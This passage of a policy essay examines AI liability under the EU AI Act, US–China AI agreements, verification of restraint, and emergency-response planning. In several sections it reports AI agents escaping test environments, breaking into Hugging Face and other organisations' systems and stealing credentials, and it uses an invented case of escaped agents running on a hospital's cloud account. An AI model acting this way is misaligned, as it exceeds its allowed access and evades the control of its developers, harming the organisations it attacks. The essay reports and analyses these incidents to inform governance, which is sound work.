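If the check costs €2,000, the model company will do it only under joint and several liability. It could also require app firms to carry insurance, or refuse to supply those that look unreliable. The app firm has a similar reason to examine the model before building on it, though the model company is wealthier and so less likely to leave its share unpaid.

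When several companies contribute to a harm, joint and several liability spares the victim from working out how much each one contributed. The victim must still show that a particular company's product was defective. If the model worked properly and the app firm misused it, the model company owes nothing, so a cautious developer may decide that strict terms of use protect it more cheaply than inspecting its customers.

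The applicant might have gained more from the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022 to make it easier to sue companies whose carelessness with AI caused harm. It would have allowed courts to order these companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, to presume that their fault had led to the AI's mistake. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The applicant can still bring a discrimination claim, for example if penalising career breaks puts women at a disadvantage, but the rules on evidence will depend on discrimination law and her country's courts.

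### Clear duties or more paperwork

The best argument for the Act is that every task in the example has an owner. The software firm has to test the tool and answer for all of it, including the model inside, whereas the plan for the New Orleans buses listed several bodies together as responsible. Naming a safety lead similarly helped the teams of AI agents on most of the models tested.

However, a software firm cannot change or fully inspect a model it rents, whereas a safety lead could change any file. The Act requires the firm and the model company to agree in writing on what information, access and help the model company will provide. A small firm will have little bargaining power with a frontier developer and may have to accept its standard contract. The AI Office may publish template terms for these contracts, but they are voluntary.

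Critics can also point to companies' preparations for the Act as evidence that settling who is a provider and who is a deployer does not ensure that anyone reads an application. A consultant who advises companies wrote in IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that teams typically spend weeks debating which of the two they are, and then stop. They cannot show how anyone uses, monitors or records the decisions of a particular system.

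Neither side has much evidence yet because the duties for high-risk systems haven't started. The dispute over models that companies are still testing is more informative because the relevant rules already apply and the Commission has real incidents to judge.

### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

The Act excludes research, testing and development that takes place before a model or system goes on the market. It also excludes AI that exists only for scientific research. Lawmakers made these exclusions to support innovation and respect the freedom of science, according to a recital published by the Future of Life Institute. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic's Claude got into three outside organisations' systems during separate tests.

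One argument for applying the Act is that the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions". Risto Uuk, who works on European policy at the Future of Life Institute, told MLex that the law could not leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent escapes and starts operating in the real world. That is sensible as policy, but the Act's definition of real-world testing does not fit these escapes well. It refers to trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and neither company intended its models to leave the test environment.

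Another argument is that a company can put a model on the market without selling it. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes an exception for models used only internally, but the exception does not cover models with systemic risk, the category for the most capable models. The law firm Weil's guide, *Are you a GPAI model provider*, says that the Act generally does not apply to internal use, but the guide omits the condition about systemic risk, so a frontier developer that relied on it could be badly misled.

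*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) connects this argument to Hugging Face, where OpenAI's own report found that a research model meant only for internal use had played the broadest confirmed part. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four readings of the Act that would cover internal use, but treats the research exclusion as an especially complicated obstacle. A company that uses a model to write its software has clearly put it to work, but if it gives the same model a cybersecurity test that day, most people would call the test research.

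The Act's definitions also favour the companies. A model goes on the market when someone first supplies it commercially, free or for payment, for distribution or use in the EU, according to the text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A model that has run only on its developer's own computers does not obviously meet that definition. The condition about systemic risk comes from a recital, and recitals can help interpret a law's articles but cannot override them.

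The Commission told MLex in September that internal use, such as the companies' testing, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this did not give companies enough legal certainty. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises Euronews' reporting that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but that the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests.

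By early December, the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or in January. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could tie that failure to models the companies already sell in Europe, because the companies clearly have a duty to assess the risks of those models.

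The responsible company is easy to identify here, so this is not a problem of many hands. The gap exists because most of the Act's duties begin when a company puts a model on the market, and these models did their damage before that. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) similarly argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

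The same cut-off can also impose duties on people the lawmakers meant to protect. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academics who publish their papers' models or code on sites such as GitHub or Hugging Face may become liable under the Act. An exemption for open-source systems protects many of them, but not those whose systems count as high-risk. A university could have legal duties for a small recruitment experiment it put online, while a frontier developer had none for a far more dangerous model it was still testing.

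Lagodinsky thinks the danger begins as soon as the technology exists, even if the public cannot use it yet. He also thinks the Act would need updating if the exclusion turned out to be as broad as the companies might hope. Lawmakers could base the duties on a model's capabilities, which would cover a frontier developer's tests and exempt most universities. The AI Office would then have to supervise unannounced models, and it would need far more than 36 people to do so.

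## Agreements between governments on AI risk

The AI Act binds only companies that do business in Europe, but an escaped AI agent can break into a computer in any country, as happened at Services Australia. Governments that want protection from each other's accidents need agreements with each other. They can agree to talk, share information, test models together, or hold back from something they would otherwise do. The first three require a government to give up little compared with the fourth.

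| Arrangement | What it asks | Who takes part | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| International network of AI safety institutes, November 2024 | Test models together and compare methods | At its founding, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US | China |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Discuss risks and warn each other of incidents | The US and China | All other countries |
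| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, November 2026 | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts | Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies | The US, China, Google and Meta |
| US–China understanding on military AI, November 2026 | Keep humans involved in military decisions | The US and China | All other military powers |

### Testing together

AI safety institutes are public bodies that test models and study how to test them better. In their network's first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes put the same questions to one of Meta's Llama models to see whether they would get the same results. In a second exercise, covering ten languages, the network found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English and that people still had to check the work of automated graders. A third, in 2025, tested AI agents for fraud, cyberattacks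 and leaks of sensitive information.

Every member gains from this work. Kenya gets tests in Swahili that it might not have developed alone, and the other members learn whether their methods work in more than one language. No member had to give anything up. The first two exercises used open-weight models, so the results could not delay a launch. The same was true when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models.

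In December 2025, the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain and the United States had already taken "safety" out of the names of their own institutes. The new name describes the joint tests fairly well, since they were meant to improve measurement. The network has no rule about what a government must do if a model does badly on a test.

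### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls that meeting a mismatch, because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Later that year, the two presidents affirmed in Lima that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of US government, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

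The debut of Anthropic's Mythos model revived talks between the US and China, and officials quoted in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) said it had alarmed both governments. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to start a dialogue. On 20 September, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Chinese officials in New York and proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, as Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. The proposal left out chip export controls, one of the main disputes between the two countries.

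After Xi's visit to Washington, the U.S. and Chinese governments announced, in almost identical sentences, a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in or by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), but the Chinese text called it AI.

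Neither text defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. There is no public evidence that either government has used the channel.

The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy warns that one country could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. Suppose an American company's agents escape from a test and break into a Chinese power company. Chinese investigators would see an attack from the United States, and a quick call from Washington might stop China from retaliating.

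However, a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. To be believed, Washington might have to hand over something useful, such as the agents' logs or a list of the credentials they had stolen. This information would help the victim but could also reveal how an American model works.

Governments can warn each other only about what they know. OpenAI was slow to recognise its part in the Hugging Face attack and slow to report the Medicare breach. A hotline between governments would not have shortened either delay. Its usefulness depends on domestic rules that make companies report quickly, and on someone being there to answer.

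A government may also refuse to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the two countries need a habit of talking before an emergency. The dialogue could build that habit if it meets regularly. Bessent expected it to also cover methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

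### Humans in military decisions

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The scope of the promise is uncertain, because the first phrase covers every military decision and the second only major actions. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the promise would work.

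This is the only one of the four arrangements that calls for governments to hold back. They give up little in peacetime, because neither government wants to lose control of its own forces. In a fast-moving conflict, they could give up more, since the side that waits for a human decision may lose time. An officer who approved each target after a two-second glance at a screen would arguably satisfy the agreement's wording, and neither government can watch the other's command posts to see how long its officers take.

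A more precise promise would be harder to negotiate. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy has called a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, partly because AI might have benefits there. It recommends looking for red lines that both countries can accept.

### Larger groups and looser promises

France, Canada and four other countries signed the Paris Call on 9 November together with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the agreement sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. It promises outside testing only "where appropriate", so a signatory can refuse a test by calling it inappropriate. Its shared alerts add little between those three companies, which already exchange warnings through the Frontier Model Forum. The alerts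 would add more if the companies also sent them to the six governments.

Two weeks later, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His request does not bind any country. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so a successor will have to press governments to meet the deadline.

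### Chatham House's diagnosis

In March 2026, before any of that year's agreements, researchers at Chatham House, a London policy institute, argued that no one should expect more than this kind of result. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) said that the political economy of AI made coordination "close to impossible". It argued that better summits and clearer principles would not help, because the main parties wanted different things.

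They gave a different reason for each of the two leading powers. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home if it wants to, so it has no incentive to constrain them by treaty. China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Both believe the first country to build superintelligence might gain an advantage its rivals could never match.

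Other countries lack the means to fill the gap. When Britain founded its AI safety institute in 2023, it committed £100 million over two years, which Chatham House says is less than major laboratories spend in a week. Many poorer countries depend on American or Chinese technology and care more about getting access to it than regulating it. The United Nations works by consensus, so its agreements tend to include only what the most reluctant member will accept. Governments also disagree about basic facts, including how dangerous AI is.

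Wilkinson and colleagues concluded that rapid progress might come only after a crisis had made the consequences of inaction too serious to accept, though they thought limited coordination was possible in narrow areas.

Events since March support much of this. No government has agreed to let foreigners inspect a frontier model's weights or training, or to slow its companies down. Weeks before the channel was announced, Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). The US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen.

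The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards for AI during his September visit, while Trump resisted curbs. Xi's call is weak evidence that China would accept limits on its own developers, even though the report seems to make Washington the obstacle to an agreement. American companies were ahead, and the country that is behind has the most to gain from a rule that slows the leader.

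Chatham House was too pessimistic about talks between the United States and China. It wrote that competition between them had brought discussions on global AI governance to a standstill, but within two months Trump and Xi had agreed to start a dialogue. Alarm about what one model could do was apparently enough to start the talks. By the time they produced a channel, the Hugging Face attack had shown how an accident might look to the victim. Neither event was a crisis on the scale of the paper's examples, such as Chernobyl or the 2008 financial collapse.

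The prediction about middle powers also needs qualifying. Britain's institute has tested models before release, so a country without a leading developer of its own can gain some access if it hires capable staff. But this access depends on the developers' permission, which they can withdraw.

The diagnosis is hard to refute, though, because it can explain most outcomes. Its defenders can call a small agreement one of its narrow exceptions and attribute a large one to a crisis. A binding limit on training or releasing models, agreed without a crisis, would be evidence against it.

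### Why restraint is harder to verify than an exchange

A government that receives a warning can often check whether it is true, for example by trying the reported attack on one of its own models. It can't tell whether its partner has kept other incidents secret, but if so, it is roughly as well off as it would have been without an agreement.

To verify a promise to hold back on AI, a government must confirm that something is not happening anywhere in another country. Satellite photographs can show a missile silo, but chips training a forbidden model look the same as chips answering customers' questions. Inspectors could count chips and measure electricity use without learning many secrets. To find out what the chips were computing, they might have to examine code, training records or the model itself, which are what each country most wants to hide from the other. The political scientists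 Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have argued that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating can reveal too much to a rival.

Verification does not have to be perfect. Take the earlier example of two companies in a race, at the lower estimate of risk, and replace the companies with governments. Each gets 50 if both go slowly, 60 if it races alone and 26 if both race. If one government cheats and the other discovers it in time, the other will start racing too, since 26 is better than the 0 it would get by holding back. If *q* is the chance of discovery, cheating does not pay as long as

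*q* × 26 + (1 − *q*) × 60 < 50,

which means that *q* must be above about 29%. Suppose each country has 50 data centres large enough to train a forbidden model, a cheat uses one of them, and inspectors can visit 15 chosen at random while the training is under way. They would have a 30% chance of picking the right one, which is just enough.

Inspectors need to visit more sites if a government thinks winning would be worth much more. If racing alone brings 100 instead of 60, the chance of discovery has to exceed 68%, and inspectors need to visit 34 of the 50 sites. A government that thinks a rival's victory would outweigh everything else would want even more inspections. The calculation also assumes that inspectors know about every site and recognise forbidden training when they see it. If a government cheats at a data centre that isn't on their list, they won't find it, however many sites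 they visit.

In the earlier example of two companies, a company that shared a warning and got none in return lost only 1, whereas a party that goes slowly while its rival races loses 26 at the lower estimate of risk. Agreements to go slowly therefore need much better verification than agreements to exchange warnings, even though going slowly is harder to verify.

### Rivals who feared the same accident

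Chinese specialists have argued that China and the United States can cooperate more without first trusting each other. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, wants practical cooperation alongside competition. The newsletter aisafetychina quotes a Tsinghua scholar who considers a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic but favours narrow steps where both sides share a risk, such as technical exchanges on safety evaluation and parallel exercises based on the same scenario. One shared risk is that a terrorist could use either country's AI to build a biological weapon, which neither government wants.

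The Cold War provides some evidence that rivals can agree to share information. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971, while each had thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at the other, they agreed to notify each other of any accidental or unexplained incident that could lead to a nuclear detonation. Five months after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, governments adopted a convention that requires countries to report nuclear accidents likely to spread radiation across borders. All three measures involve sharing information, as the US–China channel does, and rivals could accept them because each side feared an accident and neither had to give up a weapon.

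Shared fear of a weapon was not enough to make governments restrain themselves. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. It left out underground tests, which were harder to distinguish from earthquakes, and the two sides had not agreed on inspections. The Americans had wanted seven a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviets had offered three. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned an entire class of weapons without any inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme.

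The Soviet Union eventually changed its position on inspectors. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors visited Soviet bases and watched missiles being destroyed, which would have been hard to imagine in 1963. China's refusal to admit outsiders may not be permanent either, but the inspectors in the Soviet Union were counting large objects and did not have to examine software.

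Following the example of the test ban, governments could start with conduct that a rival can observe from outside. For instance, they could agree to stop their companies from publishing the weights of models that could help someone build a biological weapon. Each government could check the other's compliance without entering a data centre, because publication is public. China would give up more under such an agreement, because it has been courting other countries with open-source AI, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. Beijing would probably want something in return, and better access to American chips is an obvious request. However, chips were the subject kept out of the September proposal, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

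## Proposals for shared emergency plans

The incident channel between the US and China would let either government warn the other, but neither has announced what it would do after receiving a warning. Companies and public agencies have a similar problem within a single country. If an AI system caused serious harm, the response would involve its developer, the cloud companies whose servers it ran on, the organisations it damaged and probably several regulators. The Frontier Model Forum defines incident response as containing an incident, limiting its damage and recovering from it.

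To prepare well for emergencies together, organisations would have to agree beforehand who does what, and pay for staff and equipment they might never use. This may be the hardest form of preventive coordination, because each organisation has to plan for a failure it hopes will never happen, and its plan may not work unless the others have compatible ones. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that AI governance has neglected this kind of planning and proposes a public registry of emergency plans.

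### Safety policies that cover one company

The leading developers have each published a safety policy that lists dangerous capabilities and the precautions the company will take when a model acquires them. Anthropic has AI Safety Levels, OpenAI classifies risks as High or Critical, and Google DeepMind has Critical Capability Levels. Mengesha credits these policies with clear triggers and named decision-makers. But each trigger leads to action only inside the company and concerns one type of hazard, such as cyberattacks.

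Some plausible emergencies would not fit these categories. A cyberattack might disable the biosafety controls in a research laboratory. A model might copy itself to outside servers but fail to improve itself, leaving everyone unsure how dangerous it was. Mengesha finds no triggers or procedures for such cases in the current policies. He warns that in a crisis, the organisations would either be having the critical conversations for the first time or not know how the others make decisions.

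Mengesha still thinks prevention comes first, but it can't be perfect. If a developer faces 100 dangerous incidents and has a 99% chance of stopping each one, the chance that at least one gets through is 63%. How much harm it then does depends partly on people outside the company, and he thinks extra effort may now achieve more if it goes into preparing them.

### Why companies underinvest in preparation

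Preparation burdens whoever has to slow down, restrict a product or keep a team on standby, while its benefits are spread across society. This seems to contradict Barrett's prediction that countries would rather stockpile vaccines than prevent the release of a pathogen, but the incentive to prepare depends on who would suffer the damage. A hospital that keeps spare staff for an AI failure protects its own patients, while a developer that pays for an emergency team may mostly be protecting other companies' customers.

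Companies also benefit from keeping their plans vague. According to Mengesha, ambiguity gives them bargaining power with regulators and competitors, whereas a written trigger exposes the trade-offs they have made and reduces their managers' discretion. A company that has promised to switch off a model under stated conditions can't easily keep it running to protect sales once those conditions are met.

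Setting the trigger is also difficult, because either kind of error can do harm. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tests a day and its alarm wrongly flags one harmless test in 1,000. If each alarm shut down the model, there would be ten unnecessary shutdowns a day. If the developer demands stronger evidence before acting, it may recognise a real escape too late. OpenAI's on-call staff faced this choice two weeks before the Hugging Face attack and let the test continue.

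Monitoring needs staff and fresh data every year. Without them, Mengesha writes, it is reduced to periodic check-ins that give no early warning. Preparation then looks like even worse value, so companies have less reason to pay for it.

Mengesha also cites the Magdeburg threshold experiments and attributes the failures there to players' uncertainty about what others would do. That explanation is doubtful because the players had announced their pledges to each other and still gained by holding back, an incentive that exchanging plans would not remove.

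### How the registry would work

Mengesha calls his proposal a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would run it in four steps:

1. An independent panel of technical specialists, with rotating membership, writes a library of possible emergencies and the rules for judging plans.
2. Developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies each file a plan for each relevant scenario. A plan states what would trigger action, what the organisation would do, and what staff, money or equipment it has set aside.
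3. The authority compares the filings, looks for gaps and overlaps, and suggests changes. It also scores the plans and Mengesha would have it stress-test them.
4. Drills and real incidents show which plans and scenarios were wrong, and the panel updates the library.

Good plans could earn an organisation lighter regulation, access to publicly funded computing power or the right to bid for government contracts. A plan's score would also affect how often auditors visit and how much capital a company must hold. An organisation could post a bond or take out a form of insurance, and would forfeit the money if the event that triggers its plan occurred and it failed to act.

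The bond might have to be very large. Suppose switching off a model for a day costs a developer $100 million, and the authority could prove in only half of cases that the trigger had occurred. The developer would then save money by keeping its promise only if the bond were more than $200 million. But a bond of that size also gives the developer a reason to file a trigger that almost no event would meet. The panel would have to give such triggers low scores, and a good score would have to be worth enough to the developer to outweigh the risk of losing the bond.

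### Four plans that conflict

An invented case shows what the authority might find when it compares the filings. A developer's agents escape from a test, steal passwords and start running on a cloud provider's servers, in an account that belongs to a hospital network. The hospitals also use the same developer's model to check prescriptions and schedule operations. The four organisations have filed these plans:

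| Organisation | If | Then | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | It confirms that the agents are its own | Tell the regulator, and switch off the model for all customers for at least 24 hours | An on-call team of 20 |
| Cloud provider | It sees an attack coming from a customer's account | Suspend the account immediately and wipe its servers after two hours | Automated security software |
| Hospital network | The developer's model stops working | Switch to a backup system in its own cloud account | Enough extra staff to work on paper for six hours |
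| Regulator | The developer reports a serious incident | Order everyone to preserve evidence and release the relevant logs | Three technical specialists |

Each plan looks sensible alone, but together they leave three of the organisations waiting for each other. The developer needs the cloud provider's logs to confirm that the agents are its own. The cloud provider won't release one customer's logs to another company without an order from the regulator, and the regulator won't issue an order until the developer reports an incident. Meanwhile, the cloud provider wipes the servers, which destroys much of the evidence.

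The hospitals are worse off because their backup is in the account the cloud provider has already suspended. When the developer eventually identifies the agents and switches off the model, the hospitals can work on paper for six hours, but the model will be off for at least 24.

Most of these conflicts are fairly easy to fix. The regulator could issue a standing order that lets the provider release logs under stated conditions. The provider could copy the servers before wiping them, and the hospitals could keep their backup with another cloud company. All four organisations would benefit from compatible plans and none would gain much by returning to its old one, so this part of emergency planning is close to mutually beneficial coordination.

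To cover the remaining 18 hours, someone has to pay for more hospital staff, a longer-lasting backup or a separate version of the model that the developer can safely leave running. The registry would reveal the gap but provide no money to close it. Similarly, the Hurricane Pam planners knew a month before Katrina that New Orleans had buses but not enough qualified drivers.

### Chatham House's advice

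Wilkinson and colleagues, the Chatham House researchers who thought a crisis might be necessary for rapid progress, also recommended ways to prepare for one. They want governments to draft agreements in advance so that they can be adopted quickly when political support appears. Their example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which extended the Montreal Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial chemicals. Because a draft led by the United States had existed for years before governments were ready to agree, they reached the final agreement faster.

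Under proposals to draft an emergency agreement in advance, the draft should settle the main obligations and technical terms, and consist of separate parts that governments can combine to suit the crisis. It should also rely on existing bodies for enforcement where possible. Governments could work on the draft without committing to sign it, and could postpone the hardest questions about enforcement and who pays. That makes drafting easier, but agreements on restraint tend to fail over those questions, and governments would still have to bargain over them during the emergency.

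Personal contacts may be useful even without a treaty. In May 2017, the WannaCry malware locked files on more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and demanded payment. Some British hospital trusts shut down their systems as a precaution because central advice had not reached them early enough. Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre coordinated with private companies, partly through informal contacts. By the evening, an independent researcher had stopped the malware from spreading by registering a web domain. An AI emergency could be much harder to contain, because WannaCry was a narrow technical problem and Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier.

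Wilkinson and colleagues also recommend:

- emergency lines between governments and regular contact between their technical experts
- formal crisis duties for AI safety institutes, with teams from allied countries ready to help each other
- emergency powers that start under conditions set in advance, such as the power to demand data or temporarily restrict a system, with limits that courts can enforce
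- agreements between companies on their roles in a crisis, which must hold despite commercial rivalry.

They admit that current conditions are "highly unfavourable" for agreements of the last kind.

Mengesha cites the International Health Regulations, which require countries to report dangerous outbreaks within set times, as a model for AI. Those rules were in place when COVID-19 appeared, yet most governments improvised separate responses. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute this to the World Health Organization's lack of enforcement powers, disputes about the origin of the disease and competition for vaccines. Mengesha accepts that countries promised more than they were able to carry out, and treats this as a reason to start practising early. It is at least as good a reason to doubt plans that have no funding or authority.

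National governments may not have assigned these responsibilities even among their own departments. In February 2026, the British government received a parliamentary question about the mechanisms coordinating its preparations for losing control of an AI system. In a reply published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister described the AI Security Institute's research and a fund of up to £27 million for alignment projects, but named no coordinating mechanism.

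### What officials learned from exercises

Several groups have rehearsed AI emergencies in tabletop exercises, in which participants discuss how they would respond to a fictional crisis as it unfolds. RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila developed exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on these exercises, in which 15 to 20 officials in each country played members of a cabinet.

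Criminals in the scenario were using FlowGPT, a fictional model with government backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. The officials had no agreed definition of a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they were in one. They could not test the model independently and had to rely on its developer's account of the danger. Acting against the developer also meant admitting that the government had backed a dangerous product.

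In the second round, another developer released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. The officials lost the influence they had when dealing with a single company. They wanted international cooperation but found negotiation too slow during the crisis. Their priorities included agreed thresholds, independent testing and international arrangements that governments could activate quickly.

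Uncertainty about who caused a crisis would make plans harder to write. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercise sessions in which participants advised the US president during a simulated global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI acting by itself. They also wanted a detailed response plan before any such crisis. A single plan for "an AI cyberattack" would therefore be inadequate, because a government would need to know what to do while still unsure who was responsible.

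The Robot Insurgency sessions belong to a larger RAND series. Girven, a team member, counted 52 two-hour sessions over about a year, using nine scenarios. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) proposes preparations that include better biological surveillance and monitoring of how dangerous capabilities spread.

Exercises are more useful for finding missing information than for showing which plan would work. The organisers decide how the crisis develops, and participants' desire for a plan does not show that it would help. Each European session also brought together officials from a single government, so the sessions could not show whether a cloud provider's plan would disrupt a hospital's.

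The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has come closer to testing that. In June 2024, it brought together more than 50 AI specialists from government and industry for a four-hour exercise. In a second exercise, described in CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise*, the agency worked with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to test a draft playbook for AI security incidents. A shared playbook explains how organisations should work together. The registry would go further by collecting details of what each organisation would do and the resources it had set aside to do it.

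Companies also attend exercises for other reasons. In April 2026, 14 executives from companies including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined one at the Pentagon, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). The exercise was meant to speed up the use of AI agents in cyber defence, which could bring the companies business.

AI companies have been rehearsing emergencies privately too. Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies expect a large event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. Their planning includes worst-case scenarios but focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. OpenAI said its exercises cover a range of possibilities and do not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic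 declined to comment. The companies have an incentive to prepare for the political consequences because doing so protects them, even if preparing for the physical damage would help society more.

### Empty promises and published triggers

Organisations might file impressive plans that they can't or don't intend to carry out. Mengesha expects standard forms and dates to discourage this by making promises easier to compare. But the Magdeburg players could also compare pledges, and many still broke theirs. Bonds are a stronger deterrent, provided somebody can prove that a company broke its promise.

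Unannounced drills would help identify promises that an organisation is unable to keep. If a developer claims to have 20 people on call, the authority can phone them at three in the morning and count how many answer. Drills are less useful for finding out whether the developer would give up $100 million in sales to switch off a model in a real emergency, because the developer loses nothing in a simulated shutdown.

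Publishing the triggers would create another danger. If attackers knew how much suspicious traffic made a cloud provider suspend an account, they could stay just below that level, or deliberately exceed it to make the provider shut down a hospital's systems. Mengesha suggests making the scenarios widely available but restricting the detailed plans to the organisations involved and the authority. This reduces the risk but prevents the public from judging the plans. The authority could publish the results of drills without revealing the triggers.

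A company can still game its own trigger if the trigger is secret, for example by choosing a measurement that rarely reaches the required level. Outside evaluators could check the measurements. Rivals that coordinated plans to withdraw their models might also face the antitrust questions raised by a joint slowdown, which is another reason for a public authority to make the comparison.

Mengesha acknowledges that a registry could also lead organisations to treat filing a plan as sufficient preparation, that the panel might choose the wrong scenarios, and that companies or officials might try to influence the choice. He recommends regular reviews instead of a fixed design.

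He thinks the registry could be useful without including every important organisation, and suggests starting within one country, between two friendly governments or among a few laboratories. In the invented case, the hospital network and the cloud provider could discover the problem with the backup from their own two plans, but they would also need the developer's and the regulator's plans to discover why the other three organisations were waiting for each other.

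### Rules written in a hurry

Waiting for a disaster has a political advantage because legislators may then accept costs they would have refused before. Some rules that followed disasters have worked well, including aviation's confidential reporting system. But Wilkinson and colleagues warn that if the world waits for a crisis without preparing, the resulting system may be "badly designed and prone to failure". They add that after the 2008 financial crisis, countries with little say in the negotiations had to accept rules that others had written.

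Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* also warns that a backlash against AI could lead to poorly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres. The Institute for Progress proposes setting thresholds in advance for AI that automates AI research. A company that crossed one would then have incentives to move resources into making such research safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. Legislators could debate these thresholds before an accident put them under pressure to act quickly.

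Preparing laws in advance also gives power to whoever writes the drafts. According to Curi, company executives know that regulation can't pass now but want to influence the proposals leaders will turn to after a catastrophe. If only the companies have a detailed proposal ready, Congress may adopt it because there is no time to write another. Public agencies and independent researchers would need their own drafts and the money to keep them up to date.

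The registry is untested, and the argument for acting early does not prove that this design would work. Mengesha's minimum version needs only some scenarios, willing participants, regular exercises and a body to review the participants' plans, so a government could try it at modest cost. For example, it could give several groups the case of the hospitals and the escaped agents. Half the groups would compare and revise their plans beforehand, and half would see only their own. Observers could then measure how long the hospitals in each group went without a working system.
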